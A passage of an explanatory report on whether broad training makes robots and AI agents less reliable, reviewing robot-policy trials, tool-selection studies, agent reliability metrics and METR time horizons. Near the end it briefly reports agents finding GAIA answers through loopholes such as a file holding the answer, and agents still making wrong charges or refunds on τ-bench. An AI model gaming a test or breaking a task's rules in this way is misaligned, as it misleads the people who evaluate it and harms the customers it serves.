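Every kind of policy succeeded less often on most tasks when conditions changed, but the fine-tuned policies held up best. Broad training therefore improved robustness more than it improved success in familiar conditions. A buyer who compares two robots only in the room where they learned the task would miss most of the benefit of broad training.

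The team also fine-tuned the broad policy on five long real-world tasks absent from its training. In one, the robot cores and slices an apple, wipes the knife and puts it back in its sheath. The fine-tuned policies succeeded clearly more often than specialists trained from scratch on two of the five tasks and got clearly further on four. On the task of setting a breakfast table, the specialist never succeeded, and a fine-tuned policy beat it with only 15% of the demonstrations.

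Despite good averages, the fine-tuned policy did poorly on some tasks. In normal conditions, it succeeded at turning a cup upside down only 33.5% of the time, well below both the broad policy and the specialist trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. This freezing disappeared in changed conditions, but there the fine-tuned policy did worse than the specialist at stacking plates. Fine-tuning a broad policy is a good choice on average, but buyers still need to test it on their particular task.

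After the trial, the team found a bug in its data preparation. Training software rescales each measurement to a common range, using different settings for each data source, and the bug had applied the wrong source's settings to some of the broad training data. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The correct settings made little difference in normal conditions but improved the broad policy's performance in changed conditions. The bug therefore probably made broad training look slightly less useful than it is.

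The trial doesn't isolate the effect of training breadth, because the broad policy also learned from far more data. The team varied the breadth by first training on a quarter, half or all of the institute's tasks, and then adding the public data. When demonstrations of a new task were scarce, each increase in breadth improved the fine-tuned policy, but each also added data. Whether variety or quantity caused the improvement hardly matters to a developer who already has recordings of other tasks.

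### Practising many tasks at once

Developers using reinforcement learning have to choose whether a robot practises one task or many. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The study started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. This kind of model is a policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text. In simulated homes, π0.5 had to pick up a given object in a given room. It succeeded about 30% of the time before practising on between 1 and 144 combinations of object and room.

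The researchers tried three ways of learning from practice. The simplest trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The other two used a critic, a separate network that learns to estimate how well an action will turn out. In best-of-N sampling, the policy stays unchanged and proposes 32 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. OGPO uses the critic's scores to change the policy itself.

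On the tasks they had practised, the single-task experts did slightly better on average than the policies that had practised many. The gap seemed larger on LIBERO, whose simulated tasks have less in common. There, best-of-N sampling barely improved on the original policy when the critic had to learn 64 tasks. Practising a single task therefore appears to help more when the tasks are less alike.

Some of the experts' lead may come from more training per task. For imitation and best-of-N sampling, a multi-task run got five times as many gradient steps as a single-task run, however many tasks it covered. This also saves computing, since one best-of-N run on 16 tasks used 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 separate runs and achieved about the same improvement.

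The experts had a small lead on the single task they had practised, but they were worse than the original model at picking up other objects and gained little or nothing in new rooms. When a critic guided the learning, practising many tasks raised success by up to 58 percentage points over the original model for familiar objects in new rooms, and by up to 39 points for new objects. Imitating successful attempts helped much less.

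The kind of variety also mattered. Practising with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with other objects, while practising with eight objects, each in one room, improved performance on both new objects and new rooms. Korniak and colleagues suggest that a new object often requires a new grasp, while a new room mostly just looks different. On LIBERO, practising on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on unseen tasks, which often involved entirely different movements and goals.

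Average performance could rise even as performance on a particular object fell. After 144 tasks, OGPO did well on new objects overall but picked up an unfamiliar wine bottle only 12% of the time, far less often than the original model. Best-of-N sampling had a lower average but picked up the same bottle 44% of the time, perhaps because it never altered the original policy.

The study ran entirely in simulation. Its 144 tasks were all versions of one skill, picking things up, and a buyer might count them as a single task. The results are better evidence about coping with varied conditions than about combining different tasks, such as cooking and cleaning.

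### Merging ten specialists

*UniDex-ViTac* (Lee, Heo and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger gap for a robot hand. The hand had to grasp an object, lift it at least 20 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. The researchers used reinforcement learning in simulation to train ten specialists, one for each object. They then trained one generalist to imitate 10,000 of the specialists' successful attempts. In simulation, the specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time on average and the generalist 68.3%, a gap of 26 points. The gap was under 4 points for a bottle of bleach but almost 47 for a mug.

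That comparison doesn't fairly measure how much breadth reduces reliability, because the specialists had information that a real robot would lack. The simulator gave them the object's exact position, weight and friction, detailed contact forces, and a recorded human movement to follow. The generalist had only a depth camera's view, its own joint positions and four on-off touch signals. With those inputs it could control a real hand, and it succeeded in 73 of 110 attempts. A fair test would compare it with ten single-object policies that had the same limited inputs, but the paper reports none.

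Another of the paper's experiments gives some reason to think that breadth did reduce performance. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single policy on all ten objects, with the same inputs and network design as the specialists and about as much practice per object. It finished training at 56.0%, about 38 points below the specialists' average. This was one run, and its score comes from training while the specialists' scores come from final tests, but a difference that large is unlikely to be only noise. The network handled all ten objects but was only as large as each specialist's, so the cause could be limited capacity, conflicts between objects or both.

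The generalist with the poorer inputs still did better than this jointly trained policy, at 68.3% against 56.0%. Learning each object separately and then merging the results worked better than learning them all together. How a model learns a range of tasks may therefore matter as much as how wide that range is.

### Can one model replace its own specialists?

Physical Intelligence has used a similar method on a larger scale. It had used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate versions of a model called π\*0.6 for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. In April 2026 it announced π0.7, a single model with about five billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the model performs about as well as the specialists on all of these tasks without task-specific fine-tuning. It completed more items per hour than the specialists when assembling boxes and folding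 button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item.

These tasks are harder than picking up a mug. In the espresso test, for example, the robot has to dispense and tamp the coffee, lock the filter into the machine, make a double espresso and put the cup on a saucer, in the right order. Ai and colleagues say the success rate is often above 90% on tasks from the model's training, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

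The training data included attempts that the π\*0.6 specialists had made during their own training, along with many failures and clumsy demonstrations by people. Imitating this mixture would normally produce a mediocre average of good and bad technique, so the developers labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale of one to five and any mistakes. In use, they ask the model for a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. Versions without the labels, or without recordings of earlier models at work, did worse on all the tasks, mainly in speed.

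In a laundry-folding experiment, the developers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, and on all of it. Adding lower-quality data could make the model worse without the labels, but the model kept improving when the labels were included. Contradictory examples of the same task can therefore cause harm that looks like the effect of a broad dataset, and they can also affect a robot trained for only one task.

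The result is good evidence that a generalist doesn't have to be less reliable than specialists. It is weaker evidence that specialists are unnecessary, because π0.7 learned partly from the specialists' attempts, so someone had to build them first. π0.7 is also newer than the model the specialists came from, so some of its performance may reflect general improvements. The paper doesn't compare π0.7 with copies of π0.7 that were each fine-tuned on one task, which would be the most useful comparison.

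An operator can also give π0.7 instructions far beyond what it does dependably. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Operators could have included the air fryer in the model's deployed scope from the first day, but they couldn't yet have relied on it to do the job.

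Other general models have done worse in tests. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 300 household tasks in simulated kitchens, with 100 human demonstrations of each task. Across 50 test tasks, the best model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, had an average success rate of 20.0%. Its rate was 43.0% for single skills such as opening a drawer, 9.6% for longer tasks it had trained on and 4.4% for longer tasks it had never seen.

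These scores don't show that breadth reduced reliability, because the test had no single-task policies for comparison. Length alone could explain much of the drop from single skills to longer tasks. If each step succeeds 43% of the time, two steps in a row succeed about 18% of the time and three about 8%. A hundred demonstrations per task may also be too few to train any kind of policy well.

### The tasks that reach 99%

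The highest success rates come from models fine-tuned for a single task. *GEN-1* (2026), from the company Generalist AI, reports 99% success on three tasks. The company first trained a model on over half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices, and used no robot data at this stage. It then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data, so the results are for specialists that began with broad training.

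| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns compare the same earlier model with and without pretraining, so they isolate its effect. Average success rises from 19% to 64% with pretraining. The further rise to 99% could have several causes, because GEN-1 also added more data, reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model. The models without pretraining scored low partly because they had so little robot data. A specialist trained from scratch on hundreds of hours of demonstrations might do much better, though at far greater expense.

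Generalist AI doesn't state how many attempts the 99% figures are based on, but it describes some long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, and folded 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts. As a rule of thumb, after n successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. That gives upper limits of 0.17% for the blocks, 1.5% for the boxes and 3.5% for the T-shirts.

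The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody chose the best run out of many. A company demonstrating its product has an incentive to choose a good run, so the limits are probably too favorable. They still show how much reliability can differ between tasks. A robot that was exactly 99% reliable would have about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure, but only about a 1 in 70 million chance of packing 1,800 blocks without one. The company says that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99% and that others would need a higher rate to be useful.

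It also reports that the robots improvise, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside it. This helps them recover from accidents, but the company concedes that untrained behaviour is sometimes a liability. A robot that improvises may succeed more often than one that stops when something goes wrong, but its failures may be worse.

Commercial robots have mostly been trained the same way, broadly at first and then with fine-tuning, at least where their makers have published details. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes two customers that use fine-tuned versions of the company's π0.6 model. One of them, Ultra, has robots that pack online orders in warehouses, and one robot ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The companies chose to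 show this single shift, so the usual figure could well be lower.

The other customer, Weave, uses robots to fold laundry for a laundromat in San Francisco, and remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's broad training halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. This supports including the target task in the broad training as well as in the fine-tuning. It isn't evidence that training on a wider variety of other tasks would have helped, because the added data was about laundry.

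A robot that often needs help can also deliver nearly perfect work to the customer, because a remote worker who takes over in time prevents a failure. The intervention rate is therefore a better guide than the success rate to how much labour the robot saves, and to what would happen if the connection to the remote staff went down.

### What 99% means on a production line

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, counting only the folding. At that pace, a robot would fold about 2,380 boxes in an eight-hour shift. Real output would be lower because the robot also has to fetch and put away the boxes, but the calculation, which treats failures as independent, shows what different success rates mean in practice.

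| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 238 | 2 minutes | practically zero |
| 99% | 24 | 20 minutes | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 2.4 | 3.4 hours | 9% |
| 99.99% | 0.24 | 34 hours | 79% |

Whether 24 failures are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If a person can fix a badly folded box in a minute, the robot needs 24 minutes of attention per shift, and one worker could look after a dozen or more robots. If a failure damages a phone, or sends an empty box to a customer without anyone noticing, the same rate could be unacceptable. Failures also add up along a production line. If ten robots each do one step on the same product, and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of the products come out right.

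At these rates, small differences between generalists and specialists matter. A generalist at 98% would fail 48 times a shift where a specialist at 99% failed 24 times. None of the controlled trials above could detect that difference. With 50 attempts each, both policies would most likely have at most two failures. Testers would need about 2,300 attempts with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the research also concerns tasks with far lower success rates. The Toyota team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, because these separate good policies from bad ones most clearly. A method that raises success from 40% to 60% may or may not help a robot get from 99% to 99.9%.

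### How the evidence bears on each comparison

The robot studies suggest that a model of fixed size loses some reliability when it learns many tasks at once. The loss was slight when Korniak and colleagues trained a large pretrained model on related tasks, and apparently large when Lee and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on ten objects. No study here held the total amount of data fixed while varying only the number of tasks, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. There is much better evidence that broad training is useful preparation for specialising in one task. The Toyota trial and the GEN-0 results both support this, and the Toyota trial used blind testing.

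For a buyer who needs one job done in a fixed place, a fine-tuned specialist is therefore still probably safer than a generalist. The π0.7 results weaken that conclusion, but they come from one company's tests of its own model against older specialists. If the robot will work in new rooms or with new objects, narrow fine-tuning is also risky, because training on one task made Korniak and colleagues' policies worse at others. Fine-tuning on varied versions of the job looks like a sensible compromise.

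There is almost no evidence about deployed scope, because none of these studies varied only what a robot model was allowed to do. The Toyota policy that sometimes carried out the wrong task suggests that restricting a robot's tasks might or might not make it more reliable. An operator who only asks such a robot to set the table has narrowed the instructions, but the model can still produce the movements for other tasks. Software agents are easier to test, because an operator can remove a tool and run the same task again.

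## Do software agents fail more as they are given more tools and kinds of work?

Agents that read the descriptions of all their tools before each choice usually make more wrong choices as the list grows. Accuracy falls severely for small models, but some large models do slightly better with a hundred tools than with only the few they need. An agent can avoid much of this loss by first searching its tools for a few likely ones. General models have also become far more likely to complete a task, and to complete it again on a second attempt, while taking on more kinds of work. They have improved much less at recognising which tasks they will fail.

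### How an agent picks a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. For each tool, a developer writes a description with the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. The software running the agent puts these descriptions and the user's request into the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on when it writes. The model then writes the name of a tool and a value for each input. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again to get the next step. To refund a customer, the model might call a tool that looks up the order, then one that issues the refund using the order number, an amount and a payment method.

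Every tool description in the context can influence which tool an agent chooses, even if that tool is irrelevant to the request. Agents most easily confuse tools that do similar jobs. For *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 functions from a public test, including "calc_area_triangle", "calculate_triangle_area" and "calculate_area".

A long list of tools also takes up space in the model's context, which has a fixed maximum size. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, found that the descriptions of 120 tools for managing private networks took up more than 166,000 tokens in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of Alibaba Cloud's security products has 921 tools, too many to fit in the context of any of the six models they checked. Gemini 3 Flash could fit the most, at 774.

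Extra text can make a model less accurate even when it fits in the context window. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, tested this with documents instead of tools. On a multiple-choice task, a model answered 66% of questions correctly with 10 retrieved documents in its context and 50% with 100. With a different search method, its accuracy fell from 68% to 58%. Each condition had only 50 questions, so chance could account for some of these drops.

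An agent can also pick the right tool but give it the wrong inputs, such as the order total when it needs the price of one item. Repantis, Singh and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that lists wrong tools and wrong inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

### What happens as the list grows

Li, Song and colleagues gave tools from ToolBench, a public collection, to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus and listed all of them in its context. The model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% from a list of 640. Its error rate nearly tripled while the list grew about 43-fold.

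Most jobs need several tools. If a job takes five choices and nothing corrects a wrong one, an agent that is right 92.4% of the time makes all five correctly in about 67% of jobs. An agent that is right 78.2% of the time does so in about 29%. Real agents may fail less often than this, since a tool often returns an error after a wrong choice and the agent can try another.

In a separate test by the same team, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list of tools grew. Doing nothing is usually less harmful than, say, cancelling the wrong order, so a longer list may reduce success more than it increases harm.

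In *LongFuncEval* (2025), Kate, Pedapati and colleagues measured drops in performance of between 7% and 85% as they gave models more tools. A buyer therefore can't predict much from the number of tools alone and has to test the specific model.

These experiments test the effect of adding tools, which is not quite the same as adding kinds of work. If similar tools cause most of the confusion, adding payroll tools to a refund agent could make it only slightly less reliable, while adding a second refund tool with slightly different rules might do more harm. That seems likely, but the measurements above don't distinguish between the two cases.

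### When a longer list helps

Repantis, Singh and colleagues also argue on mathematical grounds that an agent should never be shown all its tools. Their measure compares how often a search finds at least one useful tool with how often a random draw of the same size would. If an agent has 58 tools and four are useful for the current request, a random list of five includes a useful one about 31% of the time, while a perfect search would always find one. A list of all 58 always includes a useful tool, so no search can beat chance, which the researchers describe as a collapse.

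The calculation is correct, but it covers only the search. The model still has to choose from the list, and it may choose well however the list was produced, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

In *InData*, K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could analyse sensitive data without seeing it or running their own code, so the agents could use only a set of 100 approved tools, such as one that computes the mean of a column. An easy question might be what Japan's highest recorded water use per person was. Hard questions took the better models about 16 tool calls on average.

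For each question, the researchers took exactly the tools used in a solution known to work. They then compared how each model did with only those tools and with all 100. The questions and the model stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of deployed scope. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 |
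|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.0 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1 | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5 | 97.3 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6 | 93.7 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Jamba-3B | 24.3 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The four larger models did better on easy questions with the full list, and three of them also did better on hard ones, though gpt-oss-120B did only slightly better. The small models did much worse. Another small model, Hermes-7B, answered 43% of easy questions when given the needed tools and none when given all 100.

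K and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains to flexibility. The short list contained only the tools used in one known solution, so a model couldn't take a different route. It might also have lacked a tool for checking its work. For the same reason, an operator who limits an agent to the tools one procedure requires could make the agent less reliable.

The comparison favours the full list of tools for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, because the researchers kept only questions that one or the other had already answered with all 100 tools and some hints. But the researchers didn't use gpt-oss-20B to select questions, and it gained between 4.6 and 5.0 points at every level of difficulty. Several of the small models had special training in calling tools, so the table doesn't prove that size is what matters. It also doesn't show how the larger models would perform with 640 tools.

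K and colleagues also tested a more drastic restriction, limiting gpt-oss-120B to approved tools. It answered 69.6% of all the hard questions correctly, compared with 94.0% when it could write and run its own code. The gap probably exaggerates how much the restriction reduces accuracy, because the researchers had discarded questions on which code written by several other models disagreed. Still, the agent gave more correct answers when it was allowed to run code, which greatly widens what an agent can do. The restriction was for security, and an operator might well accept more wrong answers to keep patient records private.

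### Searching before choosing

An agent doesn't need to read every description each time. It can send a search query to separate software, which returns a short list, and then choose from that list. The chance of ending up with the right tool is

P(right choice) = P(right tool is on the list) × P(model picks it, given that it is on the list)

A longer list raises the first probability and tends to lower the second.

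Li, Song and colleagues built such a search for Alibaba Cloud. It ranks the tools twice by comparing the request with their descriptions, once using embeddings and once using shared words. Embeddings can match a request to "shut down my server" with a tool for stopping a computing instance, while shared words help with product names and technical terms. The search then combines the two rankings and returns the top 15 tools.

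When Qwen3.6-plus could search the company's own 3,616 tools, it picked the right one 81.6% of the time. Without a search it couldn't do the task at all, because the tool descriptions stopped fitting in its context at around 750 tools. The last column in this table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Search method | Right tool on the list | Right tool chosen | Chosen when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
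| Embeddings and shared words | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Search model fine-tuned on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

The best search missed the right tool in fewer than 2% of cases, so nearly all the remaining errors came from the model's choice among the 15 tools it was given. This choice was harder than the one among 15 ToolBench tools, where the same model scored 92.4%. The tool collections differ, but a search also fills the list with the tools most similar to the right one, which are the easiest to confuse with it.

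The bottom row is a small example of a specialised model failing on tools it wasn't trained on. The fine-tuned search model found the right tool nearly every time on ToolBench, whose tools it had trained on, but it did worse than the general-purpose embeddings on Alibaba Cloud's tools. The researchers consider it impractical to retrain the model every time the catalogue changes.

Searching also saves time and money. In a test with 372 tools, it cut the average time to choose a tool from 55.7 seconds to 6.2 and the text processed from about 506,000 tokens to 21,000. Operators therefore have a reason to use it even if their model performs well with a long list.

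#### How long the short list should be

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues trained a small program to choose how many tools to list for each request by going down the ranked tools one at a time and deciding when to stop. With its lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the rates were 76.8% and 60.9%.

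A fixed list of five always leaves out the right tool when the search ranks it sixth or lower. For ToolBench requests where it ranked between sixth and twentieth, the flexible lists included it 16.7% of the time. Over all ToolBench requests, though, the fixed list included the right tool slightly more often (64.7% against 61.9%), because the program sometimes stopped too early. Neither rate is high enough for unattended work. The researchers deliberately kept the program simple, so a better design might do well both on lower-ranked tools and over all requests.

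#### When the search misses

A search for the right tool can fail when the request contains too little to match. Some of Alibaba Cloud's customers typed only an identification number, which has no meaning to compare with a tool's description. On one set of real requests, the search ranked the right tool in the top 15 only 80.8% of the time. Having a language model rewrite the requests barely helped, because the model couldn't determine whether a number belonged to a server or a user. Supplying rules that link a number's format to the type of thing it identifies raised the figure to 99.5%.

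Requests also tend to name a goal but not the steps towards it. Someone who asks for a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, may first need a private network to put it in, and a search for "load balancer" may not return the tool that creates the network. With 3,616 tools, a single search found every prerequisite for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1%, but repeated searching never succeeded on long chains of prerequisites. Li, Song and colleagues solved the problem by working out in advance which tools depend on which others and adding the missing ones to the list.

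Adding tools to a library can also make the search for the right ones worse, even when the model is given the same number of tools. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested three models on problems from four science subjects. Software retrieved three tools at a time from a library of 100, 250 or 500, searching with either the whole problem or a single step of it. Accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and search method. Many of the differences were small, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.8% to 24.0% on materials science with whole-problem searches, below the 30.1% it scored with no tools.

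Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to similar tools, which push the right one out of the search results or distract the model when both are returned. They tested old models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B), so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But the first problem could persist, because even a better model can't choose a tool that the search didn't return.

#### A broad repertoire with narrow choices

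An agent can handle many kinds of work while choosing from only a few tools at each step. Anthropic's software for agent developers allows up to 10,000 tools and by default returns at most five per search. An agent set up this way could handle both refunds and payroll while reading only a handful of tool descriptions before each action.

Showing an agent only a short list of tools reduces confusion but doesn't limit the damage it can do. If a payment tool is in the catalogue the list is drawn from, a badly worded search can bring it up, and the agent can then use it. An operator who wants to rule out unauthorised payments has to remove the tool or block the action in software.

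### Have models become more dependable as they became more general?

Operators let a model do more by giving it more tools. Over the same period, developers have also trained models on more kinds of work. If that training made models less reliable, newer ones might succeed more often overall but be more erratic, more sensitive to wording or worse at judging their own work.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who defined the four properties of reliability, also measured them in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

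Each model attempted each task five times, with its settings as close to deterministic as the provider allowed. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and their data, or made tools fail 20% of the time. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and had another language model look for rule violations and judge how serious they were. They computed twelve metrics from these data.

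They concluded that large gains in accuracy over two years had brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which show the contrast between the least and the most accurate of the 15 agents.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability score (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
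| Same outcome on repeated attempts (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Performance kept after rewording (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Match between confidence and success rate (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 67% | 99% |

#### Consistent failure counts as consistency

The small rise in the overall score is partly a result of how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, so an agent gets full marks for consistency on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for one task is

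consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 when an agent succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, and 0.36 when it succeeds in four. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 mainly because it failed so consistently. Similarly, robustness is the ratio of an agent's success rate under changed conditions to its success rate under normal ones, so an agent that succeeds 17% of the time in both gets a perfect score.

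There are good reasons to measure reliability this way, since an operator can plan around an agent that always fails at the same things. But it is not per-task reliability in the sense of whether the agent will do the job. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that too. Expanding the square and averaging over tasks gives

average of p² = (consistency − 1 + 4 × average success) / 4

which comes to 0.117 for the least accurate agent and 0.763 for the most accurate. After a small correction for having only five attempts per task, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is about 10% for the first agent and 75% for the second. If the first attempt succeeded, a second one also did so about 63% of the time for the least accurate agent and 94% of the time for the most accurate.

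The better agents are much more dependable on this measure, pass^k with k = 2. So "reliability has barely improved" is true of the Princeton score, but someone who wants a refund handled correctly every time is much better off with the newer models.

#### What has improved and what hasn't

A buyer can learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording a request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search. K and colleagues found a similar effect on their hard questions. When they changed only details such as capital letters and underscores in column names, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120B fell from 69.6% to 61.0%.

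Newer models break fewer rules. The violations that remain on τ-bench are most often wrong charges or refunds.

Newer models are also better at estimating their average success, but not at identifying which tasks they got wrong. The most accurate agent gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. A company that sent this agent's least confident work to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of its mistakes. The best of the 15 agents on this measure ranked the success higher 75% of the time.

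The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. In the latest update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The study hasn't tested the stronger models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra. Its τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points.

Early versions of the study understated how consistent agents were. An error in the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent's five attempts didn't all end the same way, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. The researchers corrected this in the final version. They also closed several loopholes through which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that held the correct answer next to the question. The main conclusion stayed the same after both changes.

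### High scores on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, tests models on questions that are easy for people, so task difficulty is a much less likely explanation for mistakes there than on GAIA. The five best models scored 96–98% on single answers, but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers in a family had to be right.

That drop is smaller than random mistakes would produce. If a model made mistakes at random on 2% to 4% of answers, it would get all sixteen right only 52% to 72% of the time. The actual figure of 86% suggests that the models repeatedly get the same limited set of questions wrong. The best models are therefore closer to the steady agent that always fails at the same task than to the erratic one that might fail at any.

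Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An operator could respond by not giving such a model work that depends on reading images. A model that made a few mistakes in every kind of work would be much harder to manage.

### Longer tasks at lower odds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

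Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. Its original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. For the slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks at a 50% success rate, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was as good or better at 80%, where people might start to rely on a model.

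If a model had the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times its actual 80% horizon. So it must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while succeeding at many long ones.

The ratios for these two models were about 9% and 20%. If the same range held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly two and a half to five hours. This is only a guess, because the ratio varies between models, but those tasks would still be several times longer than any that models could complete even half the time at the start of 2025.

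A time horizon averages results over different tasks of similar length, so it doesn't show whether a model performs consistently on the same task. Measuring that requires running each task repeatedly.

### Why breadth may not explain these results

None of these trends isolates the effect of training a model for more kinds of work. Newer models have had more varied training, but they also differ in size, the amount and quality of their data, and how much they reason before answering. Rabanser and colleagues found that models that reason at length were generally more reliable, whatever else they were trained to do. Broader training could therefore reduce reliability even as overall reliability rises, if the other changes outweigh the loss. Reliability could also fail to improve for reasons unrelated to breadth.

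In the two Princeton tests, reliability improved more on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of airline tools, than on GAIA, where it can browse the open web. The wider range of tools may explain this gap, but the tasks also differ, and the researchers note that difficulty or the testing method could be the cause. A fair test would add GAIA's browser and file tools to the airline agent's existing tools and have it repeat the same airline tasks.

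Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. They suggest that a large model can solve a problem in more ways, and so varies more from one attempt to the next. If so, the added inconsistency would come from greater ability and not necessarily from breadth, since a company's small and large models probably learn from similarly varied data.

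The other two measurements have the same limitation. The mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* are concentrated in vision, which looks more like one weak skill than a general loss from learning too much, but no narrowly trained model took the exam for comparison. METR's horizons describe what a model can do over a mix of tasks, not how its training affected any one of them. These results do show that developers have made models more general and more dependable at the same time. Finding out whether a narrower model would be even more dependable requires direct comparisons between general and specialised models.

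## Do specialised language models beat general ones in their own field?

Specialised models tend to do better than general ones when they have learned from data the general models never saw, such as hospital records or a company's own labelled documents. When the knowledge in a field is mostly public, newer general models have often done better. Medicine has examples of both. Almost all the strong specialised models also had broad training, so their successes don't show that narrow training alone would have been enough.

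### Finance and mathematics

A general model soon beat BloombergGPT, a model specialised in finance, on a financial task. The financial data company Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2023, using 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. But on a set of questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% with no special training in finance, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was about the same age but almost certainly much larger, so the financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT, though not enough to make up for the difference in general ability.

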